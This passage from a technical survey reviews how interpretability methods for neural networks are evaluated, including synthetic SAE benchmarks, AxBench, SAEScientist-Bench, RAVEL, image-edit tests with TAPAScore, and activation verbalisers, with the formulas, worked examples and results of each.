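Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is useful mainly for finding failures. SAEs are designed for data in which features are directions, so an SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a real model. Schwettmann and colleagues similarly describe FIND as testing abilities that are necessary but not sufficient.

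This argument works only if the built case is easier in every way that matters, which isn't always true. In SynthSAEBench, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a small language model with about 2,000 dimensions. With 6,000 dimensions and random directions, even ten trillion features would overlap less. So an SAE could fail in SynthSAEBench because of overlap that would be less severe in a larger model.

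FIND can also be harder than labeling real neurons. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on concepts when it had to find activating words itself, but 0.89 when it was given two. Researchers labeling a real neuron usually have many activating examples. Failing the harder version of FIND is therefore weak evidence that a method would fail on real neurons, though missing an exception to a rule is a more worrying sign.

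One compromise is to plant a known answer in a trained network, for example by fine-tuning a model to hold a secret. Most of the network stays realistic, but only the planted part has a known answer.

### Whether rankings carry over to real models

There is some evidence that SynthSAEBench results for SAE designs transfer to real language models. On real models, Matryoshka SAEs also do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are about equally good. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as evidence that their results transfer. But these patterns were already known when they built the benchmark, and Matryoshka SAEs rank near the bottom under the recipe used by Korznikov and colleagues. The evidence would be stronger if SynthSAEBench predicted the ranking of a new design before anyone had tested it on a real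 model.

Checking such a prediction would also require a reliable ranking from real models. When Chanin scored four very different SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44. For four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was only 0.08. So for small design changes, benchmarks on real models don't give a consistent ranking for artificial data to reproduce.

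The evidence for labelling methods is also mixed. The MAIA paper reports that MAIA's descriptions predicted behaviour better than those of baseline methods on both artificial and real neurons. However, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), the study with crowd workers, found that MAIA's labels for real neurons had lower correlations than those of Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect on both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Labelling 100 neurons with MAIA for that study cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer, including repeat runs for about 30 neurons that had received no description at first. The two studies measured success differently, so they don't show that results on artificial neurons fail to carry over to real ones. A direct test would score the same methods on both kinds of neuron with the same measure.

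## Concept lists tested on generated texts and images

Functions and networks built for testing have known answers, but they may not resemble trained networks. Other researchers use a trained network and generate the inputs instead. They name a concept, prompt a generative model for examples of it, and use the prompt as the label. The method being tested must then find or use the representation that matches the concept.

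### How AxBench generates its texts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a dataset called Concept500 for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of four layers, two per model, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels that language models had written for SAE features on Neuronpedia. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which contain it, and about 72 test texts. They made the texts in four steps:

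1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics. For a concept such as syntax errors, the examples should contain faulty code, not a discussion of it.
2. For the positive texts, GPT-4o mini answers instructions of that kind and works the concept into each answer.
3. For the ordinary negatives, the Gemma model under test answers randomly chosen instructions of all kinds. All concepts share these texts.
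4. For the test set only, GPT-4o mini also writes hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept but lack it.

AxBench bases its hard negatives on words with several meanings. GPT-4o mini lists phrases related to the concept, keeps the ambiguous ones and writes texts that use them in an unrelated sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a savings bank. That text would reveal whether a unit responds to the word "bank", but not whether it responds to lakes and seas as well as rivers.

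Wu and colleagues test detection by scoring each text based on the activations of its tokens. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues push the model towards the concept while it answers ten instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. They try 14 steering strengths, choose the one that scores best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five.

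### Detection and steering results

The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. The difference in means is the average activation vector for the positive texts minus the average for the negative texts.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
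|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered best, and simple directions trained on labelled texts detected concepts much better than the SAE features did. A method that detects concepts well does not always steer well, since the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features.

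The word-count classifier reached 0.914 without using the network's internal representations. Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical regularities in machine-written text. These may include differences between two models' writing, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A method trained on these texts can learn those differences, but an SAE feature chosen by its label had no such training. The detection scores may therefore exaggerate how far SAE features trail the trained methods.

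### Concepts taken from SAE labels

Taking the concepts from SAE labels puts SAEs at a disadvantage to probes when a label is wrong, even though it seems to favour SAEs by ensuring that every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. For example, Ronge and colleagues' "hazards" feature activates on the word "exposure". Given its label, GPT-4o mini would write about hazards. A probe could learn to detect hazards from those texts, while the SAE feature would score poorly on a concept it never represented.

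Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results are at least partly due to the labels, which they say often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Their results support this. When they ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Some of the increase may come from the cues in the texts, but the increase suggests that the feature labeled with a concept is often not the best one in the dictionary for detecting it.

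Better detection did not improve steering, however. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. To measure the effect on the output, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. They then amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. If its rank is r in a vocabulary of V tokens and its probability is p, then

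P = (1 − r / V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

Few features in the sample both had a high output score and activated on the tokens they promote. One feature that activates on "primary" had an output score near zero, and strongly amplifying it made the model repeat the word "school". A feature that promotes "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

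Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and discarded features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
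| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31 most of the gain appeared before any filtering. They suggest that the rerun may have scored higher because it used different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods had to steer towards all 500. The results are good evidence that output scores help find features that steer, but weaker evidence that SAEs can compete with the other methods on the full list.

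Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They matched SAE features to tags using a version of F1 that adjusts for how common each tag is, and kept the 50 best pairs. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA on several of the websites, though it remained below prompting. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in AxBench.

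Jørgensen and Hansen also used the output score as a filter, but removing it made little difference. Better labels only partly explain their results. The selection must have helped too, because the selected features steered better than random ones even towards their original Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so they tested whether well-matched features steer, not whether an SAE has a good feature for any given concept.

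They also found that the AxBench judge had given a concept score of 0 to several answers that clearly contained the concept. A low score in a steering test can therefore be due to the label, the feature or the judge.

### SAEScientist-Bench

AxBench assigns a feature to each concept in advance, while *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the feature themselves. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept and a layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the agent must choose one of 131,072 SAE features. The tasks cover concepts such as text in Portuguese, job postings and weather forecasts. Three of the 17 concepts are tested at two layers.

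The agent writes its own texts and uses a tool to see which features they activate. In the "cat" task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat. It then wrote hard negatives, and the feature's activation was 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". Opus concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose a different feature.

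Tan and colleagues compare each choice with a reference feature, using eight positive texts, eight hard negatives and four neutral texts per task, all hidden from the agents. For Portuguese, the hard negatives include a Spanish translation of one of the positive sentences and English sentences about Portuguese grammar and pastries. These negatives are more varied than AxBench's and can expose a feature that responds to Romance languages in general.

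A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three highest token activations. Tan and colleagues calculate three scores:

Rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r + r_ref)

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T − T₀) / 4)

In the first formula, r is the feature's average rank by activation among all 131,072 features on the positive texts, and r_ref is the reference feature's rank. The AUC compares the positive texts with the other twelve. T is GPT-4o's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in the steered model's answers to 20 instructions. T₀ is the higher of the ratings without steering and with steering along a random direction of the same length.

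Ten agents attempted every task three times. No single agent was best on all three scores.

| Score | Reference features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The agents came close to the references at separating texts but were far behind at steering. They made some of their mistakes by simply misreading their own measurements. In one Portuguese run, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had been more active on its English control text (4.50) than on the Portuguese text (3.81).

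### Marking against one reference feature

The selectivity test favored the reference features. Tan and colleagues took the "cat" feature from a public Neuronpedia preset, but they chose most of the others by searching for candidates and checking them on the same 20 texts they later used to test the agents. A feature that passed this check was bound to score well on those texts, so the true gap in selectivity is probably smaller than six points. The steering test used separate instructions, so the reuse of texts does not explain the larger gap in steering.

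The references were not always the best at steering either. For property listings, the reference scored 39.4, while two features chosen by agents scored 90.0 and 94.4. However, 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers these two produced were broken or badly repetitive, and their steering strength was tuned for each feature, while the reference's was fixed. This task was also unusual. On 13 tasks where every agent had chosen a different feature from the reference at least once, the agents' alternatives averaged only 10 to 20 points for steering.

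The rank score depends most on the choice of reference. In one Portuguese run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the test texts perfectly, as the reference did, and steered slightly better (88.75 against 85.00). Its average position was 643, within the top 0.5% of the dictionary. But the reference's average position was 13, so Sol's rank score was

100 × 2 × 13 / (643 + 13) ≈ 4

This lowered its average over the three scores to 64, compared with 95 for the reference.

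Sol had a good reason to prefer its own feature to the reference feature. One of its hard negatives, an English description of the Portuguese language, activated the reference feature at 33.67 but did not activate Sol's. Two Portuguese passages in the same test activated the reference feature less strongly, at 20.96 and 26.81. Claude Opus 4.8 tried a French text about Brazil, which activated the reference feature at 45.58, compared with 10.02 for a Portuguese passage. The label "text in Portuguese" is therefore incomplete, though the reference feature does not respond to every mention of the Portuguese-speaking world, since it was inactive on an English text about Portugal.

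The benchmark's own hard negatives did not reveal this. The highest activation on them was 13.0, just below the lowest activation on a positive text, 14.4, so the reference had a perfect AUC. A perfect AUC with eight hard negatives shows only that the feature activates more strongly on the positive texts than on those eight.

A dictionary may also contain several good features for a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features with directions similar to a trained probe's tend to steer about equally well. If an answer key accepts only one of them, an agent that finds another will lose marks. Tan and colleagues suggest using several references, which would reduce this problem for the rank score. The selectivity and steering scores don't have this problem because their formulas don't include the reference.

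### Unlabelled content in generated examples

When the prompt is the label, an example is labelled only for what the prompt mentioned. An image generated from "dog" may also show a lawn, but it will not be labelled "lawn". If that image is later used as a negative example for "lawn", it will be mislabelled. Ordinary photographs used as negatives have the same problem, since some of them show the concept being tested. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this makes evaluations with generated examples favour labels that are too narrow.

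*CoSy* is one such evaluation for labels of neurons in vision models. It uses an image generator to make pictures from the label, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, such as the ImageNet validation images. Its two scores are the AUC, without credit for ties, and the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

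Suppose a neuron responds to pets, with an activation of 10 for dogs, 8 for cats and 0 for everything else. Among the control photographs, 5% show dogs and 5% show cats. Pictures generated from "dog" have a mean activation of 10 and an AUC of 0.95. If the generator draws equal numbers of dogs and cats for "pet", those pictures have a mean of 9 and an AUC of 0.925. "Dog" scores higher than the correct label, "pet", on both metrics because neither measures whether a label covers everything that activates the neuron.

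A score such as F1 or correlation would penalise "dog" for leaving out the cats, but calculating it requires knowing which photographs show dogs. If every control photograph were treated as a negative, each real dog among them would lower a correct label's score. Researchers who generate examples therefore tend to use scores that change little when labels are missing. For the same reason, these scores barely change when a label is too narrow. In the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues, the mean activation difference fell for only 60% of real neurons.

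The checks in *CoSy* could not have revealed this bias. They compared each output neuron's true class with a randomly chosen class, and for ResNet18 the average AUC was 0.98 for true classes and 0.47 for random ones. A random class is usually unrelated to the true one, so the test contained few labels that were only slightly too narrow. *CoSy* also checked the generated images themselves, which activated the output neuron of their class slightly more than real photographs did.

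AxBench has a milder form of the problem. It uses the same ordinary negatives for every concept, so some may contain the concept being tested, especially if it is a common word or type of phrase.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated examples only to measure precision. Recall can then be measured on existing data, with people or a model judging whether the label fits the inputs that activate the unit. Huang and colleagues combined the two measurements in this way for GPT-2 neurons. Alternatively, a model can label every input for the concept, whether or not the input was generated from the concept's prompt. This fills in the missing labels but adds the labelling model's errors.

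A dataset maker can also specify more of the content before generating it. *ConceptCaps* (2026), a dataset of captioned music, first models which attributes tend to occur together, then generates the captions and the music. Listing the attributes of each piece leaves fewer of its properties unlabelled, and the combinations are more plausible than random ones. But realistic combinations make it harder to tell which attribute a unit responds to. If distorted guitars usually come with loud drums, a unit that responds to the drums will also score well for "distorted guitar".

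## Pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute

Researchers call two inputs that differ in exactly one labelled attribute a counterfactual pair. For example, two recordings that are identical except for the guitar would show whether a unit responds to distorted guitars or to the loud drums that accompany them. If the unit's activation is the same for both recordings, the unit does not represent the guitar. Adding more recordings that contain both distorted guitars and loud drums would not show which one the unit responds to.

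For some attributes, nobody can find or write a pair of inputs that differs in nothing else. No city is just like Paris except that it is in Japan, and replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" changes the continent and the language as well as the country. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore swaps the attribute inside the network instead of in the text. Huang had earlier used the same kind of swap to test OpenAI's neuron labels.

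### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL lists 3,552 cities, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Some prompts ask for an attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and other texts only mention an entity, such as "Tokyo is a large city".

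Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in a model's activation space holds a city's country. To keep the arithmetic short, let the activation vectors have two numbers and the direction have weights (0.6, 0.8). The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation vector at the last token of "Tokyo". If it is (6, 3), its value along the direction is 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.
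2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and stop at the same layer, at the last token of "Paris". If the vector there is (2, 1), its value along the direction is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.
3. Raise this value from 2 to 6 without changing anything at right angles to the direction. The new vector is (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2).
4. Let the model finish the sentence.

The researcher then repeats the swap with prompts about the other attributes. If the direction encodes only the country, only the answer about the country should change.

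| Prompt | Normal answer | Correct answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe |
| People in Paris speak | French | French |

Huang and colleagues compute two scores from many such swaps. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the other city's value for the target attribute. The isolation score is the share after which the model still gives the original value for a different attribute, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is their average:

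disentanglement = ½ × (cause + isolation)

A swap that has no effect would have an isolation score near 1 and a cause score near 0. Its disentanglement score, the average of the two, would be about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not by itself show that a method works.

The test makes sense only for facts the model recalls correctly. If the model already placed Paris in Spain, a wrong answer after the swap would not be evidence about the direction. For Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 2,800 entities and the prompts on which the model was most accurate. Its average accuracy on these was 94% to 97%, depending on the kind of entity. They accepted latitudes and longitudes within two degrees and checked open-ended answers, such as the duties of an occupation, by hand.

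### Which methods could separate the attributes

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the part of the vector to swap. A linear probe is trained on the attribute values. Differential binary masking (DBM) is trained by making swaps, and learns which neurons to exchange to get the desired answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained the same way, but learns which directions to exchange. The multi-task versions of DBM and DAS are also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged. The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, averaged over the five kinds of entity, for entities and prompts not used in training.

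| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The best method was trained on the objective that the test measures, which gave it a large advantage over the SAE. The SAE was also small by current standards, with 16,384 features. For new cities, it had an isolation score of 82% but a cause score of only 24%, so most of its swaps had little effect, which its average score does not show.

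No method could separate some pairs of attributes. Swapping the country tended to change the language too, and latitude and longitude also changed together. The attributes of verbs were even harder to separate. On new verbs, DAS changed the past tense in 92% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 12%. The multi-task version preserved them in 88% of cases but changed the past tense in only 1%. "Walked" and "walks" share a stem, so the model may have no separate representation of the past tense to swap.

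A low score can reflect how the model represents attributes rather than a fault in the method. If a model works out a city's continent from its country, successfully replacing France with an Asian country would also make the model place Paris in Asia, and RAVEL would count the change of continent as an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible, and they treat inseparable attributes as a finding about how the model organises knowledge.

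### RAVEL as a test for SAEs

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public SAEs on 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. They chose the features to swap by training, which gave the SAEs a better chance than choosing them with a classifier. At an early layer, directions learned by DAS scored about 95%, the model's own neurons 72% and the best SAE 73%. The other three SAEs scored between 43% and 59%. Some of the loss occurred before any swap. When they replaced the activations with one SAE's reconstruction, the model got only about half of the facts right.

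*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVEL in its collection of SAE tests. Its version uses Gemma 2 2B and covers only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. Training on 7,000 examples again selects the features. Directions learned with supervision scored 0.87, while a public SAE for the same model scored 0.71 when Chanin tested it.

Chanin also showed that RAVEL detects a fault that label tests miss. He shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each feature kept its activations but had another feature's direction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and a probing score barely changed, because neither depends on the decoder directions. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, well below the 0.5 for changing nothing, so the scrambled reconstruction had probably destroyed much of the model's information about the entities.

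However, a high RAVEL score does not show that an SAE has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random components scored about as well as normal ones (0.73 against 0.72). One likely reason is that training can pick as many features as necessary, and a large enough group of random directions can jointly cover an attribute.

RAVEL is still used. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports RAVEL scores for a new SAE design, and *C²R* (2026) reports them for a training method that reduces the splitting of one concept across several features. The training method left the RAVEL score about the same, as one might expect, because the test can recombine split features.

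Small differences are meaningful in the overall score, but not in the cause and isolation scores it averages. When Chanin repeated the test five times on one SAE, the standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score but only 0.001 for the overall score, so the cause and isolation scores must have moved in opposite directions.

### One attribute, several features

RAVEL tests how changing a unit affects the output, whereas Klotz and colleagues tested how changing the input affects the units in image models. They first matched SAE features to human annotations of 312 bird attributes in the CUB photo collection and 80 kinds of object in COCO, another photo collection. They then edited images to test whether the matched features respond when the attribute changes.

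Because a concept can split over several features, a procedure called fully-binary matching pursuit assembles a group of features and treats it as active on an image if any of them is active. Klotz and colleagues treat features as the predictors, which swaps precision and recall compared with treating attributes as the predictors. Precision is then the share of activating images that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature.

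Suppose that there are eight images, that images 1 to 4 show a striped belly, and that the SAE has three features. The best version of the procedure ranks features by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

| Feature | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
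| C | 3, 4, 7 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The procedure picks A first because A has the highest F0.5. It then removes images 1 and 2, which A already covers, and compares the features with the remaining images, 3 and 4. C now scores 0.71 and B only 0.28, so C joins the group. Together, A and C are active on images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, which gives an F1 of 0.89. No single feature has an F1 above 0.75. The procedure then stops because there are no images left to cover.

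Taking the two features with the highest F1 would have produced A and B, which together are active on the same images as B alone. In the experiments, this simpler method got worse as groups grew. For one SAE trained on COCO, groups of ten features chosen this way scored 0.16 above an untrained SAE, compared with 0.40 for groups chosen by matching pursuit. Klotz and colleagues limit groups to three features by default because larger groups brought little improvement.

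A feature can match a concept label well because of a coincidence in the data. In one SAE, the top four images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one of them showed no ball.

### Scoring the response to an edit

Klotz and colleagues made two sets of edited images with FLUX.2, an image generator that can also edit photographs. In synCUB, one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a striped belly, while the bird's pose and the background should stay the same. In synCOCO, the edit removes one kind of object from a scene.

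For each pair, they note whether the group of features matched to an attribute is on (1) or off (0) before and after the edit. The perturbation score, called TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

The pair scores 1 − (−1) = 2 if the "striped" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off, and 0 if neither group changes. The highest possible score in synCOCO is 1 because nothing is added there, so scores from the two sets are not comparable.

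To check their measures, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Label scores often fail a similar check in language models with random weights. Here the matching score fell clearly without training, and TAPAScore dropped to almost zero. Three established measures did worse:

- The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are, hardly changed.
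- The feature monosemanticity score, which uses features to predict attributes, distinguished trained from untrained SAEs on COCO but not on CUB.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that were close together in the original model stay close in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. This may be because random projections tend to preserve distances.

### Larger dictionaries match better and respond worse

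Klotz and colleagues trained four SAE designs with 128 to 4,096 features on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They subtracted the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size to adjust for chance matches.

On COCO with CLIP, the adjusted matching score rose with dictionary size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, TAPAScore rose until about the same size and then fell. For JumpReLU SAEs it stayed high until 4,096 features, and for Matryoshka SAEs it improved until 2,048. On CUB with CLIP, the matching score of TopK SAEs peaked at 2,048 features, while their TAPAScore peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. A researcher who chose by matching score alone would have picked an SAE whose features respond poorly when the attribute itself changes.

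Feature splitting might explain the decline. If a large dictionary has separate features for striped bellies on different kinds of bird, three of them may cover the annotated photographs fairly well but miss the bird in an edited photograph. Overfitting is another possible cause on CUB, where larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed new images less accurately, but not on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving as dictionaries grew.

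This tendency has exceptions. It was weaker with DINOv2, and among the Matryoshka dictionaries for that model, the largest had the best TAPAScores on CUB. Karvonen and colleagues report a similar tendency in language models. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, most designs became worse at separating concepts, but Matryoshka SAEs improved. Their evidence comes partly from spurious correlation removal, a test that Chanin recommends against.

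Klotz and colleagues also checked whether a high matching score predicts a high TAPAScore. Across SAE designs and sizes, the two scores were positively correlated on the bird images. On the COCO scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

### Whether an edit changes only one thing

Some edits are exact, such as Karne's conversion of Serbian sentences from one script to the other. An image generator offers no such guarantee.

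Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier on the original photographs and used it to check whether each edit had changed the intended attribute. It flagged 54% of the synCUB pairs. People inspected those and removed 130 of the 3,063 pairs. They seem to have removed only edits with visual artefacts or other serious faults, and kept pairs in which the edit also changed another attribute.

In a later blind check of 300 synCUB pairs, reviewers rejected 21% of the flagged pairs and 11% of the unflagged ones. Nobody had inspected the unflagged pairs before, so about one in ten of them is probably faulty. The first inspection had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so some faulty ones probably remain among those too.

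Klotz and colleagues also measured how often features matched to untouched attributes switched on or off, which happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider these figures low and conclude that indiscriminate changes do not explain the high TAPAScores, but the synCUB rate is still about one in five. The editor may have changed more than it should have, or the features may respond to more than one attribute, and these results don't show which.

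Scenes were harder to edit than birds. The researchers did not try to add objects, because a car in place of a table would look absurd. Removing an object often failed, usually because part of it was still visible. The researchers kept only 2,534 of the 9,000 generated pairs, all of which people had inspected. All the pairs for the "mouse" category were unusable.

Other concepts have no obvious edit. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used generated pairs to help label features. They moved an image's representation up and down along a feature's direction and used a generator to draw both versions. GPT-4.1 wrote a label from these contrasts, then used it to predict which other images activate the feature. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those for other kinds of contrast image, where guessing would score 50%.

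| Contrast images | Synthetic faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random real images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated pairs helped only with faces, where many concepts, such as glasses or hats, occupy one part of the image and can be edited out. Removing the water from a satellite image of open water would mean replacing the whole picture, so the image has no clear counterpart without water. Similar real images did worse than random ones on all three datasets. Meissen and colleagues take this as a sign that pairs of real images that differ in only one concept are rare. The benefit for faces also depended on which model wrote the labels. When Qwen3-VL wrote them instead of GPT-4.1, random images scored 66.9% and generated pairs scored 64.7%.

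## Activation vectors paired with statements about them

Edited inputs test one unit or a small group at a time. To test an activation verbaliser, which reads a whole activation vector, dataset makers pair each vector with a sentence or with a question and its answer.

### Where the statements come from

In LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, the statements come from a model's instructions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a proprietary language model writes a prompt that should give the target model some trait, and a question and answer about that trait. A typical question is "What is the assistant's tone?", with the answer "Formal and professional". The researchers run the target model on the prompt and record its activation vectors, then fine-tune a verbaliser to produce the answer from the vectors and the question. Some vectors come only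 from the user's message, so the verbaliser has to find traces of an instruction that appeared earlier.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind came from LatentQA. For the second, they turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and took the answers from the existing labels. For the third, the verbaliser receives the vectors for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. These examples need no separate labels, so they can be made from any corpus in unlimited numbers.

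To feed a vector v into the verbaliser, Karvonen and colleagues add it to the verbaliser's own activation vector h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula scales every vector v to ‖h‖, the length of h. Vectors from different layers therefore need no separate tuning, and only the direction of v reaches the verbaliser.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser, which writes a description of a vector, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into a vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained both models on vectors paired with summaries. To make the pairs, they cut texts off at random points, recorded the target model's vector at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbaliser learned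 to produce the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

After this warm start, training continues without labels. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructed vector ĥ is to the original h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

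When researchers plant a fact in the target model by fine-tuning, the label is true of the model even if no text in the test mentions that fact.

| Pairs | What accompanies the vector | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | question and answer | the system prompt |
| Activation Oracles, classification | yes-or-no question and answer | existing labels of the text |
| Activation Oracles, context prediction | missing tokens | the surrounding text |
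| NLA warm start | summary | Claude's reading of the preceding text |
| Models with a planted fact | the fact | fine-tuning |

### Answers that need no vector

For most of these pairs, a reader could work out the label from the text alone. A verbaliser can therefore succeed by reconstructing the text from the vectors and answering from that, which researchers call text inversion. It can also succeed by guessing.

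Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this could explain earlier results. They use "privileged information" to mean information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. Their questions came from six categories used in earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser trained on LatentQA received the vectors, while an ordinary copy of the same language model received only the text and the question.

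With Llama 3.1 8B, the verbaliser and the model without vectors each answered 64% of the questions correctly. With Ministral 8B, the verbaliser scored 61% and the model without vectors 68%. Patchscopes, an older method that inserts a vector into an untrained copy of the model, scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's vectors, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64% over the six categories. These questions therefore can't show that verbalisers do anything more than text inversion, though the result doesn't prove that they work that way.

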